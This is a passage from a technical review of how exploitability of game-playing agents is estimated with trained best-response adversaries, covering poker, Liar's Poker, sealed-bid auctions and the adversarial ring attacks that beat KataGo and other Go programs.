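*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) describes training a responder in more detail. Its agent, Solly, plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game that Wall Street traders played with the serial numbers on dollar bills. Each player holds some private digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. When everyone else has challenged, the bidder may raise the bid once more or have the digits counted. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is wrong.

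Solly learned a reduced game with three digits per player, each from 1 to 3, using the self-play algorithm that Perolat and colleagues had applied to Stratego. Dewey and colleagues froze versions of Solly from different points in its training and trained DQN responders against each one. In the three-player game, a responder took one seat and copies of Solly took the other two. They trained a separate responder for each seat, using a small network with three layers of 64 units, for a million steps. Every 5,000 steps, they turned off the responder's random exploration and measured its winnings over 1,000 rounds. They report the average of the last ten measurements.

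The responders earned about 1.0 unit per round against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. The responders' seat made no material difference.

If Solly filled all three seats in this game, the payoffs would sum to zero, so a responder's average winnings over the seats show how much one player could gain by abandoning Solly's strategy. This figure does not limit how much Solly could lose, as it would in a two-player game, because two opponents working together might take more from Solly than either could alone.

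The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 suggests that Solly became harder to exploit, which is how Dewey and colleagues interpret it. But every responder received the same amount of training, and a stronger target may require more training to exploit. Dewey and colleagues tested part of this explanation by using a network with layers four times as large and batches of 128 examples instead of 32, but it found no further exploitability. This makes it less likely that the responder was limited by network capacity, but it doesn't show whether longer training or a different algorithm would have helped. They call their figure a lower bound and say that an optimal exploiter might do better.

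They also trained a responder for the two-player game, where it won about 55% of 1,000 hands. At one dollar per unit, Solly lost $12 per 100 hands to the responder, with a standard error of $3. That margin is four standard errors from zero, so this small network found a real weakness. Elite human players, several of them former Salomon Brothers traders, beat Solly by $4 per 100 hands, but they played only 100 hands and the standard error was $10, so their margin could easily be luck.

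### How much access does the responder need?

The strongest methods need the most access to the target. ISMCTS-BR and LBR both require its full action probabilities, including those for hands it does not hold. With these, the range is exact and the search can predict the target's replies correctly, so missing information about the target does not lower the estimate. However, querying the target can take a lot of computing time. If the responder runs 800 simulations per move and each one queries a target that runs 800 simulations of its own, a single move takes 640,000 of the target's simulations.

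If the target returns only an action, a DQN or PPO responder can still train against it. The responder has to learn from wins and losses what it could have read directly from the target's range, which generally takes more games and leaves more of the target's mistakes undiscovered. The researcher can also estimate the target's action probabilities by querying it many times in the same situation. Estimating a probability of 30% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 900 queries. Doing that for all 1,225 pairs of cards that a poker opponent might hold takes about 1.1 million queries for a single decision. The sample may also miss rare actions. If the target never takes an action with a particular hand in the sample, Bayes' rule removes that hand from the estimated range whenever the target takes that action, even though the target might hold it.

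A third option is to train a network to imitate the target and let the responder consult the copy. Timbers and colleagues recommend this when the target is slow or reveals only its actions. Where the copy is wrong, the responder prepares for moves that the target would not make, so it wins less. The lower bound remains valid as long as the final games are against the real target. If they are against the copy, the estimate could be too high because the responder may be exploiting mistakes that only the copy makes.

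Timbers and colleagues used a stand-in of this kind in Go. In its simulations, the responder used only AlphaZero's policy network, which suggests moves without searching, to model its opponent. In the real games, it played the full program, which ran 800 simulations per move. This saved much computation, but the responder planned against a weaker player than the one it faced.

### What a learning curve adds

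Exploitability does not measure how hard a player's mistakes are to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because a best response beats each of them every time. In a master's thesis, Davis (2015) similarly criticizes exploitability for not capturing how likely the worst case is to happen.

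A responder's winnings over the course of training form a learning curve, which shows how much practice it needed to find the target's mistakes. Timbers and colleagues demonstrated this in Leduc hold'em with two targets of nearly equal exploitability. One always folds and is exploitable for exactly 1 chip per hand. The other comes from stopping CFR+ after seven iterations and is exploitable for 1.01. CFR+ is a faster form of counterfactual regret minimization that resets an action's running total of regret to zero whenever it turns negative. For comparison, *BluffJAX* (2026) reports an exploitability of 2.37 for a player who chooses at random and about 0.00001 for CFR+ after 1,000 iterations.

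The unfinished CFR+ strategy was harder for ISMCTS-BR to exploit than the player who always folds, which Timbers and colleagues attribute to the strategy's greater complexity. Against a player who always folds, the responder only has to discover that betting wins, whatever cards it holds. The CFR+ strategy responds to its cards and to the betting, so the responder has to learn which replies work in which situations. Judged only by their two final figures, the strategies would look equally weak.

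A responder with a different algorithm, network or amount of search might find the same mistake sooner or miss it entirely, so learning curves are comparable only when the responder and its settings are the same. Chance also affects the curves, which is why *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten PPO responders against each target.

A flat curve is the hardest to interpret. In the earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues trained responders against chess agents built on the AlphaZero method. The responders could exploit an agent trained for 50,000 steps, but not one trained for 100,000 or more. The later agents were still far from perfect. Even with search, the agent could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the responder failed because it started from random play and never won, so it had no successful games to learn from. They suggest starting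 it from a network already trained on the target's self-play games. In their later work on Go, they instead began with a weakened target and strengthened it in stages.

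## How far below the true value do the estimates fall?

When a responder wins little, either the target strategy is hard to exploit or the responder is weak. In games small enough to solve, researchers can find out which by computing the exact best response. Some responders win within 1% of what the exact best response wins, while others win nothing. Published estimates are averages over a limited number of games, so luck can push an estimate above the true value.

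### Shortfall, luck and selection

Write $\varepsilon$ for the target's true exploitability and $\hat\varepsilon$ for the estimate. Then

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon-s+e$$

The shortfall $s$ is how much more a best response wins on average than this responder does. It is never negative, so it can only lower the estimate. The term $e$ is the error due to luck in the games used to score the responder. It can raise or lower the estimate, and playing four times as many games halves its typical size.

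Lisý and Bowling removed some of the luck without playing more games. They played every deal from both seats and averaged LBR's result over all the hands the target could have held, not just the one it was dealt. Together, the two techniques narrowed the confidence intervals by roughly 20%, about as much as playing 50% more hands would have.

When researchers train several responders and report the highest score, luck no longer averages out to zero, because the top scorer has usually been luckier than the rest. In the coin game, a row player who tosses a fair coin is exploitable for 0.2, and the best response is always to show tails. Suppose ten trained responders all learn exactly this, and each plays 100 scoring rounds. The row player wins or loses 1 per round, so each score has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true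 value, so the researcher would typically report an exploitability of about 0.35, which is three quarters too high.

The remedy is to report only the chosen responder's score in fresh games. Those games didn't influence the choice, so luck again averages out to zero, and the expected score in the example falls back to 0.2. This takes little extra computation because the other nine responders don't have to play again.

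*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for systems with thousands of agents, keeps the best of three responders. One learns with PPO, one learns with REINFORCE, and one looks a single step ahead. The paper averages results over 1,000 episodes and calls the estimate a lower bound. If the same episodes are used to both select and score the winner, and the three responders are about equally good, choosing the highest score raises the estimate by about 0.85 standard errors on average. The estimate is then not guaranteed to be a lower bound even on average, though it may still be too low, since the shortfall could easily be larger than this increase.

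Choosing the highest-scoring responder inflates the estimate little when one responder is clearly better than the others. LBR's best setting won 3,302 mbb/h from Act1 and its next best won 2,597, a gap far too large to be due to luck. Against Hyperborean 2014, the top two settings were closer, winning 4,789 and 4,675, each with a margin of error of about 150. Even if they were equally good, reporting the higher result would inflate the estimate by about 45 mbb/h, or 1%. Researchers can also avoid choosing by score, as Timbers and colleagues do by averaging over a responder's last five network updates.

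### ISMCTS-BR and LBR against exact values

Timbers and colleagues tested ISMCTS-BR in games where they could compute the exact answer, including Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes, and Scotland Yard on four small maps. Some targets played at random, and the others came from stopping CFR+ after ten iterations, which leaves a sensible strategy with some mistakes. The table shows how much of the exact NashConv ISMCTS-BR found.

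| Game | Random target | CFR+ target |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 98% | – |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, Glasses | 99% | 94.9% |
| Scotland Yard, War Museum | 96% | 99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, Queen Mary's Garden | 98% | 99.6% |
| Scotland Yard, Kennington Double | 99% | 97.6% |

The estimates were never much more than 5% below the true value. Limit hold'em is far larger, but exact values are available for some simple strategies. The next table compares ISMCTS-BR and LBR in that game, using NashConv in mbb/h, summed over both seats.

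| Target | Exact | ISMCTS-BR | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
| Plays at random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

Against the random player, ISMCTS-BR fell 10% short of the exact value and LBR fell 35% short. LBR did slightly better against the player who always calls, because its formula assumes that the target will always call. Its gap of 20 mbb/h there is within the sampling error. The formula leaves out the folds and raises that a random player makes later in the hand.

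The same pattern appears in no-limit hold'em. Against a player who always calls, ISMCTS-BR won 49.7 big blinds per hand and LBR 49.0, out of about 50. Against one who calls half the time and otherwise raises, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9, while LBR's best setting won 24.4.

Estimates can fall short even against a very simple player. Against one that always raises, ISMCTS-BR found 89% of the exact value in limit hold'em and an estimated 77% in no-limit. The no-limit figure is probably too low, because Timbers and colleagues divided by an upper bound on the exact value.

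### The shortfall grows as the target improves

Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, measured how a responder's accuracy changes with the strength of its target. In the game, two bidders receive private, noisy signals of a company's value and submit sealed bids to buy it. Naboulsi mixed a near-equilibrium strategy with random bidding in different proportions, computed the exact exploitability of each mixture, and trained PPO responders against each one. The estimates are averages over five responders, which avoids selecting among them.

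| Auction | Exact exploitability | PPO estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One signal per bidder | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| | 0.0037 | 0.001 |
| Three signals per bidder | 0.966 | 0.942 |
| | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| | 0.008 | 0.000 |

The first estimate is 0.003 above the exact value. No responder can exceed the exact value on average, so the excess is sampling error. The standard error over 20,000 scoring games is about 0.01.

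In both auctions, the responder found nearly all of the exploitability of bad strategies but only about half of the exploitability of much better ones, so the estimates exaggerate progress. With three signals, when a target's true exploitability falls from 0.184 to 0.05, a factor of 3.7, the estimate falls from 0.157 to 0.028, a factor of 5.6.

Naboulsi then used an auction with eight signals per bidder, which is too large for exact calculation. The responder's estimate of exploitability was 0.999 for random bidding and 0.071 for a naive bidder, which bids its best guess of the company's value and does not account for the tendency of bidders who guess too high to win. The estimate was 0.000 for strategies trained with PPO or a variant called PPG.

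Naboulsi interprets the zero as an exploitability below about 0.04, not as a sign of a weak responder. That conclusion is too strong. The 0.04 threshold comes from auctions with one signal, and Naboulsi reports that with three signals the estimates were reliable only down to about 0.10. The calibration targets also erred by bidding at random, whereas a trained strategy may make rarer mistakes that are harder to find. Doubling the responder's training did not change its estimates for the random and naive bidders, but this shows only that it had trained enough against those two. Naboulsi does acknowledge that the eight-signal result is an extrapolation and calls it a lower bound.

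### An exact answer for the wrong set of bets

One of the poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested never groups hands together. Its makers kept its strategy small enough to compute by allowing only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. It plays with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of the competition's 200. With so few bets, an exact best response is feasible.

| Responder | Its actions | Rounds in which it chooses | Winnings (mbb/h) |
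|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | The program's four | 1–4 | 90 |
| LBR | Fold, call | 1–4 | −424 ± 37 |
| LBR | The program's four | 3–4 | −536 ± 87 |
| LBR | 56 bets | 1–4 | 1,607 ± 76 |
| LBR | 56 bets | 3–4 | 2,403 ± 87 |

Using the program's own four actions, LBR lost 626 mbb/h. A copy of the program would have done better, since it would break even on average over the two seats. Researchers can include the target itself among the responders, which guarantees that the best expected score among them is at least zero.

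The exact best response won 90 mbb/h against this program with four actions, but LBR won 2,403 mbb/h, nearly 27 times as much, once it could bet other amounts. The rules of no-limit hold'em allow many such bets, and the program has to treat each of them as one of the sizes it knows. LBR still won 1,849 mbb/h when its only bets were the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. An exploitability of 90 mbb/h would have made the program far better than any of the competition programs.

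The figure of 90 is therefore also a very loose lower bound on the program's exploitability in the full game. The best response was exact, but the calculation left out the bets that exposed the program's largest weakness.

Lisý and Bowling also tried soft translation, in which the program treats an unfamiliar bet as one of the similar sizes it can handle, chosen at random. LBR's winnings fell to 1,981 ± 224. They conclude that soft translation helps a little, but part of the drop may have come from a weaker LBR, which had to estimate the program's probabilities from ten samples instead of using the exact values. The program's actual moves came from separate samples, so LBR gained no hidden information and the lower bound remained valid.

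### Slumbot

Nobody knows the exact exploitability of competition programs such as Slumbot, but comparing two lower bounds for the same program can show that one responder fell short. Timbers and colleagues ran ISMCTS-BR against a reproduction of the 2016 Slumbot. The reproduction used data files from Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, with newer code and the settings he thought best matched the original. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/h when its actions were limited to fold, call, pot-sized bet and all-in.

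Timbers and colleagues point out that this result is higher than the 522 and 763 that LBR won against the original when it chose its actions from the first round. But LBR won 4,020 with the same four actions when it had to check or call until the turn. They regard that restriction as poker-specific hand-tuning, which ISMCTS-BR does not use. Avoiding such tuning is an advantage for a general method, but exploitability depends only on the most that any opponent can win.

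If the reproduction is as exploitable as the original, ISMCTS-BR found less than a third of the exploitability that LBR, a simpler responder, had already found. The available actions can't explain the difference, because ISMCTS-BR could also have checked or called until the turn, and it would have matched LBR if it had learned to do this and then bet well. Either ISMCTS-BR didn't learn this plan in training or the reproduction is a better player than the original. Running LBR against the reproduction under the same restriction would show which.

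LBR can miss a weakness entirely when its settings are wrong. Timbers and colleagues cite an experiment on another fixed poker strategy in which LBR's result ranged from −867 to 46 mbb/h depending only on which bets it could consider.

### How two agents can swap places

A responder that finds 95% of the exact value in Goofspiel may find only a third of it in no-limit poker. The shortfall also varies between targets in the same game, as it did in the auctions, so comparisons within one game are not safe either.

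Suppose a best response would win 400 mbb/h from one poker program, Ash, and 200 mbb/h from another, Birch. Ash's mistakes occur in unusual situations after long sequences of bets, and a trained responder wins only a quarter of the possible amount, or 100 mbb/h. Birch folds too often, and the same responder wins 90% of the possible amount, or 180 mbb/h.

| Program | True exploitability | Share found | Estimate |
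|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| Birch | 200 | 90% | 180 |

The estimates make Birch look nearly twice as exploitable as Ash, although the true values are 400 for Ash and 200 for Birch. Playing more scoring games would not correct the ranking, because each estimate already accurately measures what its responder wins. A better responder could correct it by winning more than 200 on average from Ash, since no opponent can win more than that on average from Birch.

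### Ten responders per seat

*NashDreamer* examines these errors with unusual care. The paper presents a method that learns a model of a game from experience and then trains strategies inside that model. It adds this method to two existing training algorithms, RNaD and MMD. Perolat and colleagues used RNaD for Stratego. The version of MMD used here penalizes strategies for moving far from random play.

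Two of the test games are too large for an exact calculation in this study: 13-card Goofspiel, in which the players don't see each other's bids, and Battleship on a five-by-five board. For each frozen target, the researchers train ten PPO responders in each seat, differing only in random seed. Each responder trains for 3,000 steps of 64 games and then plays 100,000 scoring games. The researchers estimate NashConv by adding the highest score from each seat.

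The table shows the estimates for targets trained for 30,000 steps, averaged over ten separately trained targets per method. The ± covers two standard deviations across those targets. For comparison, the table gives the estimate from averaging the ten responders' scores instead of taking the best one.

| Method | Goofspiel, best responder | Goofspiel, average | Battleship, best responder | Battleship, average |
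|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 ± 0.075 | 0.684 | 1.022 ± 0.150 | 0.831 |
| MMD with learned model | 0.763 ± 0.075 | 0.708 | 0.817 ± 0.161 | 0.612 |
| RNaD | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 0.279 | 1.155 ± 0.183 | 0.937 |
| RNaD reusing old games | 0.499 ± 0.074 | 0.434 | 1.223 ± 0.120 | 1.007 |
| RNaD with learned model | 0.168 ± 0.139 | 0.093 | 1.169 ± 0.256 | 0.912 |

The best responder is chosen and scored on the same 100,000 games, which biases these estimates upward slightly. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, each score has a standard error of at most about 0.003, so choosing the luckiest of ten equally good responders in each seat would add about 0.01 in total. Choosing the best responder actually raises the estimates by 0.05 to 0.08 in Goofspiel and by 0.19 to 0.26 in Battleship, so most of the increase comes from real differences in skill between seeds. With only 1,000 scoring games, luck alone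 could have added about 0.1, more than half of the lowest Goofspiel estimate.

These differences also mean that a single responder would have been a poor test. The ten responders differ only by chance, but in Battleship the average one finds about 75% to 82% as much exploitability as the best.

*NashDreamer* warns that its values are comparable only between methods tested with the same search budget, so they can't be compared with exact values. If another group trained its responders for 30,000 steps and reported a higher NashConv, that group's target could still be the better one.

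The warning could go further, because an equal budget doesn't guarantee an equal shortfall. The paper includes a check for responders that are clearly too weak. A best response must score at least as well as the target does against itself, so a lower score means the search fell short. With scores averaged over seeds, the only result in the two games that failed this check was RNaD with the learned model in Goofspiel after 30,000 steps, where two of the ten targets failed. That result also has the lowest estimated NashConv. Keeping the best responder instead of averaging removes the failure, but the method's lead may still be partly due to a larger shortfall.

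Switching from the best responder to the average didn't change which method had the lowest estimate in either game at any of the three stages measured, so the lead is unlikely to depend on a few lucky responders. This comparison can't reveal a weakness that all ten PPO responders miss, which would take a different kind of responder to find. In Goofspiel, the learned model halved RNaD's estimated NashConv but brought no visible advantage in direct matches. The paper treats the NashConv estimate as more reliable than the match results.

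### When the target trains against its own test

All these experiments freeze the target before testing it. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) instead uses the estimate as a training signal, updating the target to lower its estimated exploitability while the responders learn to raise it. If the responders were always exact best responses, this would be a direct search for an equilibrium.

With imperfect responders, the target can lower the estimate either by correcting its mistakes or by moving to a strategy that the responders handle badly. Suppose a row player in the coin game trains against a responder who always shows heads. With a fair coin, the row player earns 0.5, so its estimated exploitability is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. If it switches to always showing heads, it earns 2 and the estimate falls to −1.8, but its true exploitability rises from 0.2 to 1.2, because a player who always shows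 tails would now win 1 from it every round.

*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) expresses the problem as an equation. The paper studies an algorithm that gradually builds a list of strategies for each player. A strategy's full exploitability is its exploitability against the list plus a gap that is never negative:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{full}}=\varepsilon_{\text{list}}+\delta,\qquad\delta\ge0$$

Training can reduce the first term to zero without affecting the second. A gap can remain even if the list contains every strategy that some equilibrium uses, because the best way to exploit a particular mistake may be an action that no equilibrium player would take. Measuring the gap requires searching all strategies, not just those on the list, for new best responses to the final strategy.

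Martin and Sandholm's responders do keep learning, so they would soon switch to tails in the coin game. But a small change in the target's strategy can require a completely different response, and the estimate is too low until the responders learn it. Martin and Sandholm propose two solutions. One is a network that takes the target's current strategy as input and outputs a response, so it can retain what it learned about earlier strategies. The other is an ensemble of ten responders per player, in which the target trains against whichever is doing best.

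In some games, the ensemble was no better than a single responder. One responder did better than the others against every strategy the target tried, so the others were never selected and never improved. Martin and Sandholm fixed this by training all ten responders with weights based on rank, giving the best ten times the weight of the worst.

They report that both methods converged faster than earlier ones in small games such as three-card Kuhn poker, and that theirs converged in two games where the other methods diverged. Some of this evidence doesn't depend on the responders. They measured the distance to equilibrium in a game where the equilibrium is known, and compared the output of data-generating networks with real samples. They give no general proof of convergence, and they state that true exploitability is always at least as high as the learned estimate.

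When a target is trained against its responders, a low estimate at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of low exploitability. The target should be tested against new responders that start learning only after it has been frozen, just as a responder chosen for its score should be scored again on new games.

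## What did trained adversaries find in strong Go programs?

Both players in Go see the whole board, so a responder has no range to estimate, and a program that loses has misjudged a fully visible position. This makes Go a clean test of whether a very strong program can still have a large weakness that ordinary opponents never expose.

The players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, one after the other. White receives a few extra points for moving second, and the player who then controls more of the board wins.

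If the players alternate colours, an optimal player wins at least half of its games on average, so a responder must win more than half to prove the target exploitable. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, a win rate of $w$ gives a lower bound of $2w-1$ on exploitability. A responder that wins 75% of its games shows that exploitability is at least 0.5, out of a maximum of 1.

In theory, any program that plays imperfectly could be close to that maximum, because an opponent can win by forcing a single position in which the program makes a losing mistake. It was unclear how much computing it would take to find such a mistake in a superhuman program.

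### Two AlphaZero agents

Timbers and colleagues trained two Go agents with the AlphaZero method. One learned to value a position from the final result of the game, and the other from its own estimate 25 steps later. The final-result agent won 23.25% of the games between them. The tree-searching responder ISMCTS-BR won roughly 20% of its games against the final-result agent and 40% against the 25-step agent. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the agent that lost the match was less exploitable, and that a developer who looked only at the match might choose the more exploitable one.

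Their numbers don't support that conclusion. The responder won less than 50% of games against each agent, so neither result gives a positive lower bound on exploitability, and a copy of the target would have done better. The 25-step agent beat the final-result agent in 76.75% of games, so a best response to the final-result agent must win at least that often, nearly four times as often as ISMCTS-BR did. The final-result agent therefore has the larger proven weakness. The responder's win rates of 20% and 40% measure only how hard each agent was for that one responder to beat after a given amount of training.

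Timbers and colleagues got better results by training the responder for longer, against progressively stronger versions of AlphaZero. They started with a version that ran only one simulation per move, then continued against versions that ran 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the usual 800. The weak early versions gave the responder wins, which the team's failed chess responders had lacked.

The paper's text says the responder trained with the curriculum won around 90% of its games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, read the paper's plot as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. The 65% is the safer figure for AlphaZero as it normally plays, which they estimate is at least as strong as a top-200 professional. That win rate gives a lower bound of 0.3 on exploitability, where the earlier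 training had given none. The curriculum changed the responder's training and did not weaken AlphaZero at 800 simulations, so the earlier low win rates reflected how the responder had been trained.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Papers on Go usually call the responder an "adversary" and the target a "victim". The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but they couldn't see its weights or use them to calculate an attack. During games, their responder could only place stones or pass.

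Wang and colleagues trained the responder on games against a frozen KataGo, using only the positions where it was the responder's turn. It searched 600 positions per move and, like Timbers and colleagues' responder, predicted its opponent's moves from the policy network alone. Its network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. They wanted it to look for weaknesses rather than become another strong Go player. It could learn even from lost games, because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board. The curriculum began with older versions of KataGo and later increased the amount of search.

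The first successful responder claimed one corner and left some stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the responder passed too, which ended the game. Under the automatic scoring rules, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so it lost. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the responder used 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

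Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues argue that the result is more than a quirk of the rules, because KataGo had trained under these rules and they had set it to follow them. When they stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the responder lost all of the next 1,000 games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever side moves first loses its stones, and a program that isn't allowed to pass has to move. Another responder learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched program consistently.

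The main attack came from repeating the whole procedure against the patched KataGo. The resulting responder also beat the unpatched program, and the table shows its results against that version. A "visit" in the table is roughly one position examined in the search for a move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Responder's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
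| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against it puts its exploitability at 0.946 or more, close to the maximum of 1. More search helps, but slowly. KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits, where a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. That result comes from only 50 games, so the 95% confidence interval for the adversary's win rate runs from about 58% to 84%.

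The responder wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around some of the responder's own. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in one layer of the network that reacted very differently when a single stone was changed to break the ring. Later training against the attack altered the same channels, which suggests they are involved in the mistake.

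The responder beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It is therefore unlikely to beat KataGo simply by being the better player, which would be little evidence of a particular flaw. Its training also makes that explanation unlikely, because it used only about 14% as much computing as KataGo's had (2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor).

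### People could copy it

A Go expert on the team studied the responder's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the same attack to beat programs including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their work.

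The trained adversary did less well against other Go programs than humans using its strategy. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's moves, so its predictions were often wrong against the other programs. These win rates are far too low to give a positive lower bound on either program's exploitability, but an amateur-level player would ordinarily win almost no games against a superhuman one. The human attackers probably did better because they could adjust the plan when the opponent replied differently.

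### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's official training began to include self-play games that started in the middle of a ring attack. They made up only 0.08% of the games, but the original responder gradually stopped winning. By May 2023, it won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched 32 positions per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the responder for another 1,155 processor-days against the repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings. A win rate below half does not prove that the repaired program is exploitable in the strict sense, but a player that loses to amateurs could hardly win so often unless its opponent had a serious flaw.

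Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained responders.

| Defended program | How the new responder wins | Target's visits | Responder's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offered stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
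| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last responder in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained responder | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained responder | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The first three rows concern KataGo's own repair, which by then had run more than twice as long as when Wang and colleagues tested it. One responder found a new weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to offer it two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but the responder had arranged the board so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. This let a group of the responder's stones that had seemed dead survive. Training this responder took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.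 The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of the offered-stones attack and a newer ring attack to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another responder, which used a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training the responder for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest responder and the rest against itself, and then the responder trained against the improved KataGo. The final network lost only a few percent of its games against each earlier responder. The last responder still won 42% of its games against that network at 65,536 visits, and its training used 26% as much compute as the network's.

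A separately trained responder that had never played the intermediate networks won 81% at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the target's computing. Its win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original ring attack had spread quickly from low to high search against the undefended KataGo. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

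The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

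The transformer program lost 78% of its games to a responder adapted from the original ring attack. The original responder, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same weakness will seldom build or attack a ring, so its training games rarely show the consequences of misjudging one. They did not test this explanation directly.

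Defending against a fixed attack was easy in all of this work, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls it "quick and easy". Defending was harder when the attacker could train again. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against, but each new variation could beat a network that had learned to handle the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find varied attacks more efficiently.

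*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less compute by searching for varied game situations in which the target plays badly, without training an opponent. This may be a good way to find mistakes to train on. It doesn't replace a responder for measuring exploitability, because playing badly in a position only hurts the target if an opponent can reach that position from the start of the game.

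### What this implies for low estimates elsewhere

Before 2022, nothing in KataGo's record against people and other programs suggested that its exploitability was close to the maximum. The later experiments show that even an adversary trained specifically to exploit a program can miss a weakness this large.

The responders trained in rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the nine did poorly against the networks they were meant to beat. The last responder in the series, which trained for longer, beat all of those networks even at high search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier responders had got stuck and that the networks they faced were no sounder than the final one. Someone who saw only the earlier results could reasonably have concluded that the defence had started to work.

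The separately trained responder shows the same problem on a single target. Its training levelled off at a 4% win rate against the final network at 4,096 visits, and a second attempt from a different starting point also stalled at high search. But the last responder in the series won 42% against the same network when it searched 16 times as much. The two flat learning curves alone would have wrongly suggested that the network was sound.

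A low estimate from one kind of responder is therefore weak evidence of low exploitability. This applies to LBR's failure against DeepStack and to the zeros in Naboulsi's auctions. The evidence is stronger when responders with different starting points, curricula and algorithms all fail to exploit the target, particularly if the same responders can find known weaknesses in comparably strong targets.

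The Go results don't show that every program with a low exploitability estimate has a flaw like KataGo's. KataGo learned from ordinary self-play, while many poker programs use algorithms designed to approach an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They suggest that counterfactual regret minimization, the regularization methods that Perolat and colleagues scaled up to Stratego, or training against a varied population of opponents might produce programs that are harder to exploit. They did not test any of these methods in Go.

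### Is free access to the target realistic?

Timbers and colleagues argue that worst-case performance may matter less than results against ordinary opponents when outsiders have limited access to an agent, because they may be unable to probe it enough to find its weaknesses. KataGo's attackers could query its network as often as they liked and play against a frozen copy for thousands of processor-days, which few opponents of a private program could do.

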